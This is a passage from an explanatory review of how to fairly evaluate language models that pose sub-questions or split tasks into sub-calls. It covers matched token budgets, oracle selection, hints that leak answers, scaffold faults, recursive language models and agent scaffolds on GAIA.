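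The results for weaker models look better than they are. Madhwal and colleagues mainly report the F1 score, which combines the last two columns of the table into a number between 0 and 1. Qwen3-8B scored 0.93 on Bamboogle, but 88% of its direct answers were wrong, so a program that flagged every answer would have scored about the same.

Asking the model whether it is sure takes less computation than using sub-questions, but it usually caught fewer errors because models tended to reaffirm their wrong answers. It did better than sub-questions for GPT-5.1 on the CRAG dataset, with an F1 score of 0.66 against 0.53. Flagging an answer when either method marked it as wrong raised the score to 0.75.

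Another alternative is to ask the same question seven times. Flagging an answer only when fewer than four of the seven agreed caught 5% of GPT-5.1's errors on MuSiQue. A stricter threshold worked much better. In a comparison over three datasets, repetition with the best threshold scored 0.67 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the sub-question method scored 0.61. The sub-question method did better for the three weaker models in that comparison. Repetition had an advantage because its threshold was chosen on the same questions, but the result still suggests that much of the signal comes from the model's uncertainty rather than from decomposition itself. Both methods use about six times as many tokens as a single direct answer.

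Conflicts can also reveal faults in the test. One Bamboogle question asks for the area of the most populous city in Punjab, which could mean the Pakistani province or the Indian state. GPT-5.1 answered 159 square kilometres directly, a figure sometimes given for Ludhiana, the largest city in the Indian state. With sub-questions, it chose Lahore, the largest city in the Pakistani province, and answered 1,772. The answer key has 310 and also seems to refer to Ludhiana. Madhwal and colleagues class this as a gap in the model's knowledge, but the model may have known the relevant facts and interpreted the question differently each time.

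In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to name the tallest building in the state that contains Yosemite National Park. When answering directly, it named the Wilshire Grand Center, which matched the answer key, but with sub-questions it named Salesforce Tower. The Wilshire Grand Center is taller if its spire counts, but Salesforce Tower has the higher roof. Both questions had passed a manual check for ambiguity.

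An evaluator could therefore run a benchmark both ways and first read the questions where the two runs conflict. For GPT-5.1 on Bamboogle, that would mean reading 14 questions instead of 123. The evaluator would still have to judge each one, because most conflicts are probably real errors by the model. Deleting every conflicting question from MuSiQue would raise GPT-5.1's score from 54% to about 70% without making the test more accurate.

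## Scoring a scaffolded test fairly

Model A, the invented model from the earlier example, scored 40% with direct prompting and 80% when it posed its own sub-questions. To claim that the sub-questions revealed an ability, an evaluator must rule out four other explanations. The scaffold may have given the model more computation, more chances at each question, a hint that contained part of the answer, or a different task.

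The claim determines what must stay fixed. To show only that model A can answer such questions, a test can allow extra computation, because the model still does the work itself, but not outside hints or an easier task. To show that the sub-questions caused the improvement, the test must give the direct condition as much computation as the scaffold had. People who propose a new scaffold usually make this second claim, so they need the stricter comparison.

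### More computation

A scaffold's extra tokens may raise the score by themselves. A matched budget controls for this by allowing every method the same number of tokens. Tran and Kiela (2026) used one in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* to compare a single call with designs that split the work. In the design closest to a sub-question scaffold, a planner breaks the question into ordered steps, a worker handles each step and passes its result on, and a final call combines the results. In another, the workers handle their parts in parallel.

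The budget covered only thinking tokens, the ones a model writes as intermediate reasoning. The workers shared it, so with five steps and a 1,000-token budget, each worker got 200 tokens. The questions came from FRAMES and the four-hop part of MuSiQue. The table shows average scores over both benchmarks and four models: Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro.

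| Thinking-token budget | One call | Planner, workers in sequence | Planner, workers in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 34.2% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 38.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 39.6% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% |

From 500 tokens upwards, the single call did better than either design. It often did so with fewer tokens, because the budget was only a maximum. With a budget of 10,000 tokens on MuSiQue, the DeepSeek model used 724 in a single call and answered 41.7% of questions correctly. The sequence of workers used 1,124 and answered 32.7% correctly.

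The planner's lead at 100 tokens is less impressive than it looks. About half of it comes from Gemini 2.5 Pro on FRAMES, which scored 65.4% with the planner and 36.8% in a single call. The two designs had the same requested budget, but Google's service reported an average of 281 thinking tokens for the planner and 84 for the single call. Google describes the budget setting as a guide rather than a hard limit. Its token counts are also hard to interpret. With a budget of 10,000, the service reported 1,687 thinking tokens for Gemini 2.5 Flash in a single call, but the reasoning it returned was only about 359 tokens long. Tran and Kiela matched the requested budgets because those were the only quantity they controlled.

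They also ran newer Gemini models without a budget. Splitting the work made almost no difference for Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 49.1% on MuSiQue in a single call and 48.9% with the sequence of workers.

These results come from dividing a question among separate calls, so they are weaker evidence about a model that poses sub-questions within one call. One single-call variant came close to this: the model was instructed to list the ambiguities in the question, propose interpretations and choose one before answering. At 5,000 tokens, this variant raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on MuSiQue from 41.9% to 45.5% but lowered the scores of the two open models by 0.7 to 2.3 points.

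Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical argument for the single call. It runs as follows.

1. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything that the single call can read, including its own earlier reasoning, and M the messages that the workers pass on.
2. The workers produce M from C, perhaps with some randomness, so M = g(C). M can therefore tell us about Y only what C already does.
3. By the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, processing can lose information about Y but can't add any. In symbols, I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M), where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another.
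4. Any rule for guessing Y from M also works for someone who has C, because they can produce M from C and then apply the rule.
5. The lowest possible error rate with C is therefore no higher than the lowest possible error rate with M.

The mathematics is sound, but it describes an ideal reader who uses everything in C perfectly. Real models overlook things, especially in long texts. Tran and Kiela acknowledge this, noting that the inequality compares M with all of C, not just the part the model uses. A worker's short message could include a fact that the model would have missed in the full text.

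A more basic problem is that the proof does not include any limit on computation, such as a token budget. The number 8,051 contains all the information needed to work out that its prime factors are 83 and 97, but most people would still want pen and paper. Similarly, by the reasoning above, a chain of thought adds no information to the question it starts from, yet writing "86" clearly helps a model find radon, because the model is short of computation as well as information. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, proves a similar theorem and warns that it does not settle which method will do better with equal compute, so that question needs experiments.

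Tran and Kiela tested the assumption about context by damaging the input to Qwen3-30B on MuSiQue, with a budget of 1,000 tokens. With the input intact, the single call scored 26.0% and the workers 22.9%. Masking 30% of the tokens narrowed the gap to 23.4% against 22.1%, and masking 70% put the workers ahead by 23.1% to 22.0%. Replacing tokens with random ones also put the workers ahead at the heaviest level, but deleting tokens or adding irrelevant sentences did not. The direction of the change fits the theory, though a lead of about one point is small. Oddly, the single call lost only four points when 70% of the tokens were masked, which suggests that many of its correct answers didn't depend on the masked text.

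Another way to match budgets is to spend the extra tokens on repeated sampling and take the most common answer. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, compared seven methods with this baseline, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and 150 questions from each of two mathematics benchmarks. He drew 16 answers per question, worked out how accurate the most common answer would be for any given number of generated tokens, and compared each method with the baseline at an equal token count.

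In 36 comparisons with repeated sampling, no method did reliably better, and in ten the method did reliably worse. All ten involved a model inspecting its own work. On the harder benchmark, for example, the 7B model scored 66.7% when it criticised and rewrote its answer three times, compared with 73.0% when it used the same number of tokens for repeated sampling.

In one comparison, each model wrote eight answers, and two methods were used to select from that same set. Either the model chose the best answer, or a program picked the most common one. Picking the most common answer scored 5 to 17 points higher for the two smaller models, but only 1 to 2 points higher for the 7B model, a difference that could be chance. Models larger than 7B may well be even better judges.

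The seven methods did not include self-ask or least-to-most. The most similar was plan-and-solve, which used barely more tokens than a chain of thought and did about as well as the baseline. With 150 questions, Mirzaei could detect only differences of roughly five points or more, and so could have missed a modest benefit from planning.

Scores also depend on how the evaluator counts tokens. Mirzaei counted only generated tokens, which favours methods that reread a lot of text. When he also counted input tokens for the method in which the model picks from eight answers, that method's deficit on the harder benchmark grew from 14.1 to 16.8 points for the 3B model. Least-to-most repeats all the earlier questions and answers in every call, so it would probably look worse under this count too.

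Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine published studies of systems in which several model calls exchange messages. Of 123 comparisons in which such a system had beaten a single direct answer, 53 no longer favoured it when the baseline was repeated sampling. Only 15 of those 53 wins had been larger than chance would easily explain. Across all the comparisons with repeated sampling or a matched budget, the systems scored an average of 4.2 points lower than the baseline. But six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so these figures don't show how common such failures are in general.

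*PACE* also contains a useful rule for unequal token budgets. Suppose a scaffold uses 900 tokens and a direct answer uses 300. If the scaffold beats the most common of three or more direct answers, the gain counts, because the baseline used at least as many tokens. If the most common of two direct answers does as well as the scaffold, the evaluator can conclude that the scaffold has no advantage, since the baseline matched it with fewer tokens. Beating a single direct answer is inconclusive because the scaffold's extra tokens might explain the gain.

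### More chances

If model A has a 40% chance of answering any question correctly and makes four independent attempts, the chance that at least one is right is

1 − (1 − 0.4)⁴ = 0.87

An evaluator who marks a question as solved whenever any of model A's four attempts is right would report 87% for a model that scores 40% on a single attempt. This is called oracle selection, because only someone who already has the answers can pick out the right attempt. *DIANOIA* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) expresses a system's score as coverage, the chance that some attempt is right, times the efficiency with which the system turns coverage into correct final answers. If a program picks one of model A's four attempts at random, coverage is 87% but the expected score is still 40%.

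Sometimes the user can check an answer without an answer key. Yang and colleagues' system writes several candidate programs, runs them and uses the results to choose and repair one. On a benchmark of short programming tasks, it matched the accuracy of its strongest rival with about a fifth of the tokens. Extra attempts are useful in practice in such cases, although the feedback comes from outside the model. This kind of check isn't available for a factual question such as which element has Tesla's age as its atomic number.

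Real attempts are far from independent, because a model that fails a question once will often fail it again. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Task, Different Statement*, found that GPT-4o mini solved 43.7% of their problems with one attempt at each. With six attempts at each, it solved 54.8% at least once, compared with the 97% expected if every problem had been equally hard for it and its attempts had been independent.

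Zhang and colleagues had a language model rewrite 1,064 problems in mathematics, logic and programming in three ways. It spelled out the intermediate goals (decomposition), recast the problem as a different kind of task, such as verification or planning, or removed surface detail. Eight models then tried the original and rewritten versions with the same chain-of-thought prompt. Their average score was 56.0% on the original wording, and 83.6% when a problem counted as solved if the model got any version right.

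Selection can account for much of this gain, as the results for decomposition alone show. Each problem had only one decomposed version, so that score involved no selection. It averaged 60.5%, a gain of 4.5 points. Counting a problem as solved if either the original or the decomposed version succeeded gave 68.2%, so hindsight added another 7.7 points. Even the 4.5 points depend heavily on GPT-4o mini, which gained 19.3. The other seven models gained an average of 2.4, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest on the original wording, lost 2.7.

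For GPT-4o mini, Zhang and colleagues checked whether extra chances alone could explain the oracle score.

| What counts as solving a problem | Score |
|---|---|
| One attempt at the original | 43.7% |
| Any of three attempts at the original | 50.3% |
| Any of six attempts at the original | 54.8% |
| The original or any of five free paraphrases | 60.3% |
| The original or any of a fixed set of structured rewrites | 76.0% |
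| The original or any structured rewrite at all | 80.7% |

The structured rewrites covered 15.7 points more than the free paraphrases, so they did more than offer extra attempts at similar wordings. This doesn't prove that they made the problems easier. If a question has two possible answers, any two versions that lead to different answers guarantee a success under oracle selection, even if the model is guessing. Rewrites that change the problem's form probably produce more varied answers than paraphrases. The check also included only the model that responded most strongly to decomposition.

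It is fairer to choose the version of each problem before anyone knows which will succeed. On another 1,064 problems, GPT-4o decided whether to rewrite each one and how. Given only the problem, it rewrote 19.5% of them, and the eight models' average score on those problems fell by 5.6 points. When its instructions included which rewrites had worked for which types of problem in the first set, it rewrote 18.7%, and the average score rose by 11.0 points on those problems and by 2.0 points over all 1,064.

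So someone without the answers could gain about 2 points, compared with 27.6 under oracle selection. The gain also varied by model, with Llama 3.1 8B improving by 31.2 points on the rewritten problems and GPT-5 mini by 2.0. The blind result is less certain because some of the figures are inconsistent. Llama 3.1 8B's score fell by 6.7 points over the whole set but by only 1.0 on the one-fifth of problems that GPT-4o had rewritten, which shouldn't happen if the rest stayed the same.

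Oracle selection can also be less obvious. An evaluator might try ten prompts on the same questions and report the best score, or rerun a scaffold only when its answer was wrong. Evaluators can prevent this by fixing the number of attempts and the rule for choosing among them in advance, and by tuning prompts on separate questions.

### Hints that carry part of the answer

When a model writes its own sub-questions, they can't give it an answer it doesn't already have. But people write the scaffold's instructions and worked examples, and sometimes the sub-questions too, and any of these can contain part of the solution.

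Helpers often give away too much of the solution. *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) sorted help from people and language models by how much of the solution it revealed. In the standard condition, 14.2% of the models' help contained the full solution, compared with 5.4% of the people's. Another 45.1% of the models' help and 29.7% of the people's came close to a solution or strongly narrowed it down.

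The simplest control is to search the hints for the answer. Chen and colleagues found no keywords related to the final answer in their trained decomposer's sub-questions. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) describes a stricter version, in which a separate model receives the correct answer and one hint and decides whether the hint contains that answer or an equivalent value. Neither check would catch a hint that only narrows the possible answers. For the Tesla question, "the element is a noble gas" doesn't name radon, but it cuts the possible answers from 118 to seven.

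To catch partial leaks, an evaluator can test how well someone could guess the answer from the hint alone. *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports such a test on multiple-choice questions about images. The researchers trained small text models to pick the correct answer given the hint and the four options, without the image or the question. These models never did significantly better with the hint than with the options alone. The same test would work for sub-questions. If a model can name radon after reading only the sub-questions, the sub-questions give away too much.

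When the hint is a long piece of reasoning from another model, the answer may appear only near the end. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) describes a way to find the earliest segment that states the full answer. An evaluator could then separate the benefit of the reasoning before that point from the benefit of copying the answer. For logic puzzles whose answer is a grid, the method also records when each correct cell first appears.

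The instructions in a scaffold need a different control, one that keeps the structure and removes the content. *PROMPT* (2026) reports a pre-registered example using tumbling-E symbols, which look like the rotated letter Es on some eye charts. A plain prompt scored 74.8%, a structured prompt that included the rule for reading the symbols scored 98.6%, and the same structure without the rule scored 50.1%. The rule therefore added 48.5 points, while the structure alone lowered the score. Without the third result, a developer might have credited the structure for the improvement over the plain prompt.

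A fair test also needs to control for prompt length. *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?* (2026) compared a code-writing prompt based on Karl Popper's philosophy of science with placebo text of the same length and with a version that kept only the prompt's labels. The full prompt scored 1.2 points below the placebo in one planned comparison and 2.4 points above it in another. Both results fell short of the 5-point gain the researchers had set as the threshold for a real benefit. The full prompt did not clearly beat the labels-only version either.

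For sub-questions, the equivalent placebo is a set of questions and answers from a different problem. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran a similar control on debates between copies of Llama 3.1 8B, replacing each message with one about another question. On general-knowledge and reasoning questions, the real debate scored 56.7% and the placebo debate 55.0%. On a task where each copy had only some of the clues, the real debate scored 18.2%, below both the placebo's 24.8% and the 25% expected from guessing. Before this control, the debate had looked successful on that task because it beat a vote among copies that didn't communicate.

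### Changes to the task or the answer format

A scaffold can also change the question the model has to answer. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four benchmarks of bias, truthfulness, unnecessary refusals and sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts). One scaffold, map-reduce, split each question into parts, sent the parts to separate model calls, and used a final call to combine the results. It lowered the average score from 75.9% to 68.6%. Two scaffolds that kept the question whole changed the average by less than a percentage point.

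Most of the questions were multiple choice, and the map-reduce scaffold usually dropped the options when it divided the questions. In the 150 runs Gringras checked, the input to the first step contained options 75 times, but the text that reached the workers almost never did. The workers answered as if the questions were open-ended, and the final call had to turn their answers into a choice among options the workers had never received.

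He then added the options back to the workers' prompts and reran 200 of the questions with five models. The table shows how many answers were correct or safe.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 |

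Restoring the options recovered 91% of the loss for Claude Opus 4.6, 40% to 66% for the next three models, and nothing for Llama 4. Most of Opus's drop came from a fault in the scaffold's code, but someone who saw only the first two columns could have concluded that decomposition makes Opus less truthful or more biased. Extra reasoning was not the cause, since a chain of thought without decomposition changed the models' scores by between −0.4 and +5.5 points on a similar set of questions. The new prompts also told the workers to consider the options, so part of the recovery could come from that instruction.

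The same kind of fault could inflate a score. On 50 questions from MMLU, a benchmark of school and professional knowledge, five models averaged 85.4% when they chose from options and 76.2% when they answered freely. Some of this difference arose because a few questions made little sense without their options, and because a program marked the choices while another model marked the free answers. If a scaffold showed the options and the direct prompt did not, the scaffold would appear to help even if its sub-questions were useless. On the sycophancy questions, by contrast, free answers scored 19.6 points higher.

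Every condition should use the same question, options, answer format and marking rule, and the evaluator should read the full input to each model call. If the marking program searches for a particular word, as it did for SQuARE, the evaluator should also count how often the program fails to find an answer in each condition. If every correct answer has the same label, as in the patent study, the test also needs items with the opposite label.

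### Final answers and sub-answers

A scaffold produces intermediate answers before its final one, and an evaluator might want to give credit for them. Tran and Kiela compared the single call with the sequence of workers on 1,175 MuSiQue questions, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, and checked whether the correct answer appeared anywhere in the reasoning. Sometimes it did but the final answer was different, so crediting intermediate answers could give credit for questions that were ultimately answered wrongly.

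| Marking rule | One call | Workers in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer correct | 33.1% | 28.7% |
| Final answer correct, or correct answer somewhere in the reasoning | 35.9% | 32.3% |

The more generous rule narrows the single call's lead from 4.4 points to 3.7. But the workers mentioned about twice as many people, places and other entities as the single call did, so they had more chances to mention the right one. A model that listed every element would get credit under this rule whenever the answer was radon, but a user would still have to pick radon out of the list.

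Credit for sub-answers also favours the scaffold, because a model that answers directly may never write any. Model A got both parts right on 160 questions but the whole question right on only 80. Marking all 160 as successes would double its score and make the compositionality gap zero by definition. Sub-answers are better used for diagnosis. If the model gets Tesla's age right and the element wrong, the evaluator learns where it failed, but the question still counts as a failure.

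Marking only final answers rewards lucky guesses and shortcuts. Sub-answers can also help detect these. Model A got at least one part wrong on 10 of the 80 questions where its final answer was correct.

### A minimal comparison

A test of self-posed sub-questions needs at least the four conditions below, all with the same questions, answer format and marking rule.

| Condition | What the model does | What it controls for |
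|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | Answers the question once, with its usual reasoning allowed | Gives the starting score |
| Repeated direct prompting | Answers several times, using at least as many tokens as the scaffold; the most common answer counts | Extra computation and extra attempts |
| Placebo scaffold | Gets sub-questions and answers from another problem, of the same length | Longer prompts and the scaffold's structure |
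| Sub-question scaffold | Poses and answers its own sub-questions, then answers the target question | The condition under test |

If someone other than the model supplies the sub-questions, the test also needs a condition in which the model gets the sub-questions without the target question, to measure how much of the answer they reveal.

The evaluator should record all the tokens in every call and whether the model posed any sub-questions. In Mirzaei's experiment, one method was supposed to retry whenever the model judged its own answer wrong. The 1.5B model judged its answer right on every question, so the method never retried, which was visible only in the records of the runs. Self-ask can fail in the same way when a model skips its follow-up questions.

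Suppose model A scores 40% with direct prompting, 55% with repeated direct prompting, 43% with the placebo and 80% with its own sub-questions. The 25-point gain over repeated direct prompting is good evidence that the sub-questions themselves help. If repeated direct prompting had also reached 80%, the evaluator could no longer claim this, but model A would still be able to answer 80% of the questions.

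## Splitting long inputs and agent tasks into sub-tasks

Sub-questions add little to the strongest models' scores on short factual questions, and dividing a question among several calls often does worse than one call with the same token budget. Splitting may help more with long inputs, because a model may be unable to read the whole text at once or to use all of it well. GPT-5, for example, accepts at most 272,000 input tokens, and its accuracy drops at lengths well below that limit on tasks where most of the text matters.

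### How a recursive language model works

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a scaffold that keeps a long input out of the model's prompt. A program stores the input as a variable in a Python environment and gives the model the input's length. The model then writes code to inspect parts of the input, and that code can call a model on any part.

```
context = the long input, stored outside the model
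history = instructions + length of context
while there is no final answer:
    code = model(history)
    output = run(code)      # the code may call a model on any piece
    add code and the start of output to history
return the final answer
```

The model's prompt receives only the start of whatever its code prints, so the model can't fill the prompt by printing the whole input. It has to keep intermediate results in variables.

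One of the tests, OOLONG-Pairs, has 20 tasks with inputs of about 32,000 tokens, which fit easily in GPT-5's context window. Each line of the input gives a date, a user number and a general-knowledge question, such as "What is the current unemployment rate in the U.S.?" Each answer belongs to one of six categories, including numeric value, location and abbreviation, but the category isn't included in the input. A typical task is to list every pair of users who have each asked at least one question in either of two given categories.

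In one run, the open model Qwen3-Coder wrote code that worked roughly as follows.

```
for each batch of 100 lines in context:
    labels = model("classify each of these questions" + batch)
users = everyone with a question in a wanted category
for each pair of users:
    add the pair to answer
```

The code found 131 such users, which makes 131 × 130 / 2 = 8,515 pairs. A model that answered directly would have to write them all out, but the loop took a fraction of a second. But the model then repeated the classification five times and finally wrote out a wrong answer of its own instead of returning the stored list.

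### Sub-calls and the code environment

This scaffold gives the model a code environment and also lets the code make sub-calls. To separate the effects of these two changes, Zhang and colleagues also tested the environment without sub-calls. With one level of sub-calls, each piece goes to an ordinary model call. With more levels, a piece can go to a new copy of the whole scaffold, which can divide it again. The table shows GPT-5's scores.

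| Set-up | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Environment, no sub-calls | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| One level of sub-calls | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Two levels | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| Three levels | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

CodeQA has multiple-choice questions about large collections of code, and BrowseComp-Plus questions require facts from several of 1,000 documents. The direct scores on both are low partly because many inputs don't fit into GPT-5's prompt. OOLONG questions require totals and comparisons over the same kind of lines as OOLONG-Pairs. The OOLONG-Pairs score combines the share of the model's listed pairs that are correct with the share of all correct pairs that the model listed.

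On OOLONG-Pairs, the environment alone accounts for 43.8 points of the 75.9-point gain from direct prompting to three levels of sub-calls. The direct score of 0.1 is therefore weak evidence that GPT-5 can't classify the questions, and may mostly reflect the difficulty of writing out thousands of pairs.

Sub-calls helped most when the model had to interpret nearly every line. Adding one level of sub-calls raised scores by 20 points on OOLONG and 14 on OOLONG-Pairs, but only 4 on CodeQA and 3 on BrowseComp-Plus, where the answer depends on a few files or documents. Code can count and sort, but it can't easily classify questions by whether the answer is a place or a number. Without sub-calls, the models resorted to keyword searches, which may be why GPT-5 did worse on OOLONG with the environment alone than with direct prompting.

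The ablation doesn't fully isolate the effect of sub-calls, because the two versions also had different worked examples in their prompts. The version with sub-calls showed how to split a text into pieces and ask a model about each, while the other showed a keyword search. These examples affect how the model divides the work, so they may account for some of the difference. OOLONG-Pairs also has only 20 tasks, so the exact size of each step is uncertain.

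GPT-5 wrote the code in these tests, but the cheaper GPT-5-mini answered the sub-calls, so the scores reflect both models. The result is more impressive in one way because the help came from a weaker model, but GPT-5 was not quite answering its own sub-questions.

Using GPT-5-mini kept costs down. An OOLONG-Pairs task cost an average of $0.16 with direct prompting, $0.69 with the environment alone, $0.33 with one level of sub-calls and $0.39 with three. A few runs in which the model struggles to find an answer cost far more than the average. On OOLONG, two levels of sub-calls cost $1.10 on average, with a standard deviation of $3.25.

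Keeping the input out of the prompt also mattered. Another scaffold gave GPT-5 the full text in its prompt, along with access to code and sub-calls, and scored 28.4 on OOLONG-Pairs at $1.11 per task. The environment scored higher even without sub-calls.

*Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026) questions whether sub-calls are needed. Its method keeps the code environment without the sub-calls and uses the model's own uncertainty to decide when to revise its code. On inputs of at least 131,000 tokens, sub-calls offered only marginal gains over this method. The two results are compatible if sub-calls matter mainly on tasks as dense as OOLONG-Pairs, whose inputs were much shorter. A model without sub-calls may also need a better way to check its work than it had in the original ablation.

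In theory, separate calls could help even when the input fits in the context window. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained some models to read a whole chain of thought and others to see only the current sub-problem. With enough data, the whole-chain models matched the others on problems like those in training, but they failed on chains only modestly longer, where the others stayed accurate. A model that sees everything can learn a shortcut, such as copying a nearby value that happened to equal the answer in training. Because this concerns how models learn, a model not trained to work in separate calls may not benefit in the same way.

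### When splitting lowers the score

Qwen3-Coder's score on CodeQA fell from 66.0% with the environment alone to 56.0% with one level of sub-calls and 44.0% with three, while the average cost per question rose from $0.18 to $0.92 and then $1.65. All the CodeQA scores are multiples of 2%, which suggests 50 questions, so the first drop is probably only five answers. The further drop with three levels makes chance a less likely explanation.

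Zhang and colleagues think that deeper recursion hurts this model because the model makes many coding errors, and every new copy of the scaffold creates more chances for them. The model also tended to overuse sub-calls. On some simple tasks it made hundreds or thousands of them where GPT-5 made about ten, even though its prompt included a warning against overuse that GPT-5's lacked.

*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, March 2026), a small reproduction, found that recursion could also hurt performance on tasks a model already does well. Wang tested two open models on OOLONG and on a simple retrieval task that required finding a number hidden in unrelated text.

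| Task | Model | Direct | One level | Two levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple retrieval | DeepSeek v3.2 | 100.0 | 85.0 | 70.0 |
| | Kimi K2 | 100.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| OOLONG | DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.0 | 42.1 | 33.7 |
| | Kimi K2 | 86.6 | 60.0 | 55.0 |

In one retrieval task, DeepSeek had to report the "special magic numbers" in a text. With two levels of sub-calls, it ignored the text and listed 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, the magic numbers of nuclear physics. Its average time per retrieval task rose from 3.6 seconds with direct prompting to 344.5 seconds with two levels of sub-calls.

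Each score comes from a single run of 20 tasks, so a difference of 5 or 10 points means little. DeepSeek's fall from 20 correct retrievals to 14 is harder to attribute to chance. Its rise from 0 to 42.1 on OOLONG, the apparent success in the table, is much less convincing. Wang found that in its direct answers the model had worked out the answers but written long explanations instead of the short format the marking program required, so the scaffold may have raised the score more by fixing the format than by improving the reasoning.

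The OOLONG inputs in this reproduction were also short, at 1,000 to 65,000 tokens. In the original experiments, the scaffold consistently beat GPT-5 only on inputs longer than about 16,000 tokens. If a model can already use the whole text, splitting it adds chances for error without solving a problem.

The scaffold can also split a long chain of reasoning. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on LongCoT-mini, a set of hard problems whose parts depend on one another. In some conditions, they added hints on how to decompose the problems.

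| Set-up | Overall | Maths | Chemistry | Computer science | Logic | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 38.7 | 26.0 | 37.0 | 40.4 | 53.6 | 36.6 |
| Direct, with hints | 28.6 | 37.0 | 27.0 | 32.0 | 19.1 | 30.0 |
| One level of sub-calls | 50.6 | 5.6 | 50.0 | 11.0 | 86.7 | 93.0 |
| One level, with hints | 65.6 | 32.0 | 52.0 | 46.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

Without hints, the scaffold raised the overall score by 12 points but cut the maths score from 26.0% to 5.6%. An evaluator would have concluded that sub-calls are harmful from the maths tasks alone, or helpful from the chess tasks alone. Adding hints reversed most of the drop in maths. These were instructions to have a sub-call list the parts of the problem, solve each part in its own call, check every answer before using it, and do no maths in the model's own code.

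GPT-5.2 scored 65.6% using these instructions, which people wrote for this benchmark, rather than its own approach to decomposition. When the model had no environment or sub-calls, simplified hints lowered its overall score but raised its maths score to 37.0%, the highest in the table. No condition included the environment without sub-calls, so the gains in logic and chess could come from either.

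### Three scaffolds on GAIA

Agents add another complication because their scaffolds divide up actions such as searching the web and running code. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses*, Lumer and Paul (2026) replaced the simple sub-calls of a recursive language model with complete agents that have their own files, tools and plans. With GPT-5 as the model in both systems, this scaffold scored 81.36% on 199 long-input tasks, compared with 71.75% for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The difference isn't due to the model, but Codex is a separately built program, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra agents.

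Starace's comparison on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, varied the scaffold more systematically. It included a scaffold with a planner, an actor and a rater, and another in which the model writes a plan and then executes it. The baseline was ReAct, a single loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. Five models attempted 53 Level 1 questions and 86 harder Level 2 questions three times with each scaffold.

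The table shows the percentage of correct answers at Level 2. A software fault stopped many of the Claude runs. The first four columns of numbers leave out those runs, while the last column counts them as wrong.

| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor, rater | Plan, then execute | Largest gap | Gap if stopped runs count as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 | 26 | 20 |
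| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 6 | 6 |

Before collecting the data, Starace predicted that the gap would shrink as models became more capable. At Level 1 it did shrink within the Claude family, from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. At Level 2 there was no such trend, and Opus had the largest gap. GPT-5.5 had the smallest, so a model's developer may matter as much as its capability.

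Most of the 28-point gap for Opus could come from the scaffolds' different tools instead of the planning. ReAct had a web browser, while the two planning scaffolds both had a web search tool and a text editor. Between the two planning scaffolds, the gap is about 1 point for Opus, 11 for Gemini and 26 for Haiku. With equal tools, the gap does shrink from Haiku to Opus at Level 2, although three models are too few to establish a trend.

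The stopped runs are another source of uncertainty. An unexpected error code from an Anthropic web tool stopped 314 runs, mostly with Opus and Sonnet under the planning scaffolds. Counting these runs as wrong lowers the planning scaffolds' scores because of a software problem. But the fault tended to occur in runs long enough for the program to have removed earlier web results from the prompt. If those runs had the harder questions, leaving them out makes the planning scaffolds' scores too high. The real gap for Opus is probably between 14 and 28 points.

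Reasoning was also off for every model. The original design had it on, but it made costs unpredictable. A model that can reason before it acts may plan without being told to, so the written plan might have helped less with reasoning on. The study can't show whether turning reasoning on would have narrowed the gaps.

Longer outputs do not explain the planning scaffolds' better results. At Level 2, ReAct averaged 4,800 output tokens and 22 tool calls per attempt, while the planning scaffolds averaged about 3,000 tokens and 6 to 9 calls. They also recovered more often after a tool returned an error. In the version with a rater, this could be because the rater can send a bad answer back for another try. The planner in both scaffolds lists steps rather than posing questions, so these results are only indirect evidence about self-posed sub-questions.

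### Scaffold effects and run-to-run variation

An agent's score on the same tasks can vary from day to day, even with the same model and scaffold. A difference between scaffolds is informative only if it is larger than this variation.

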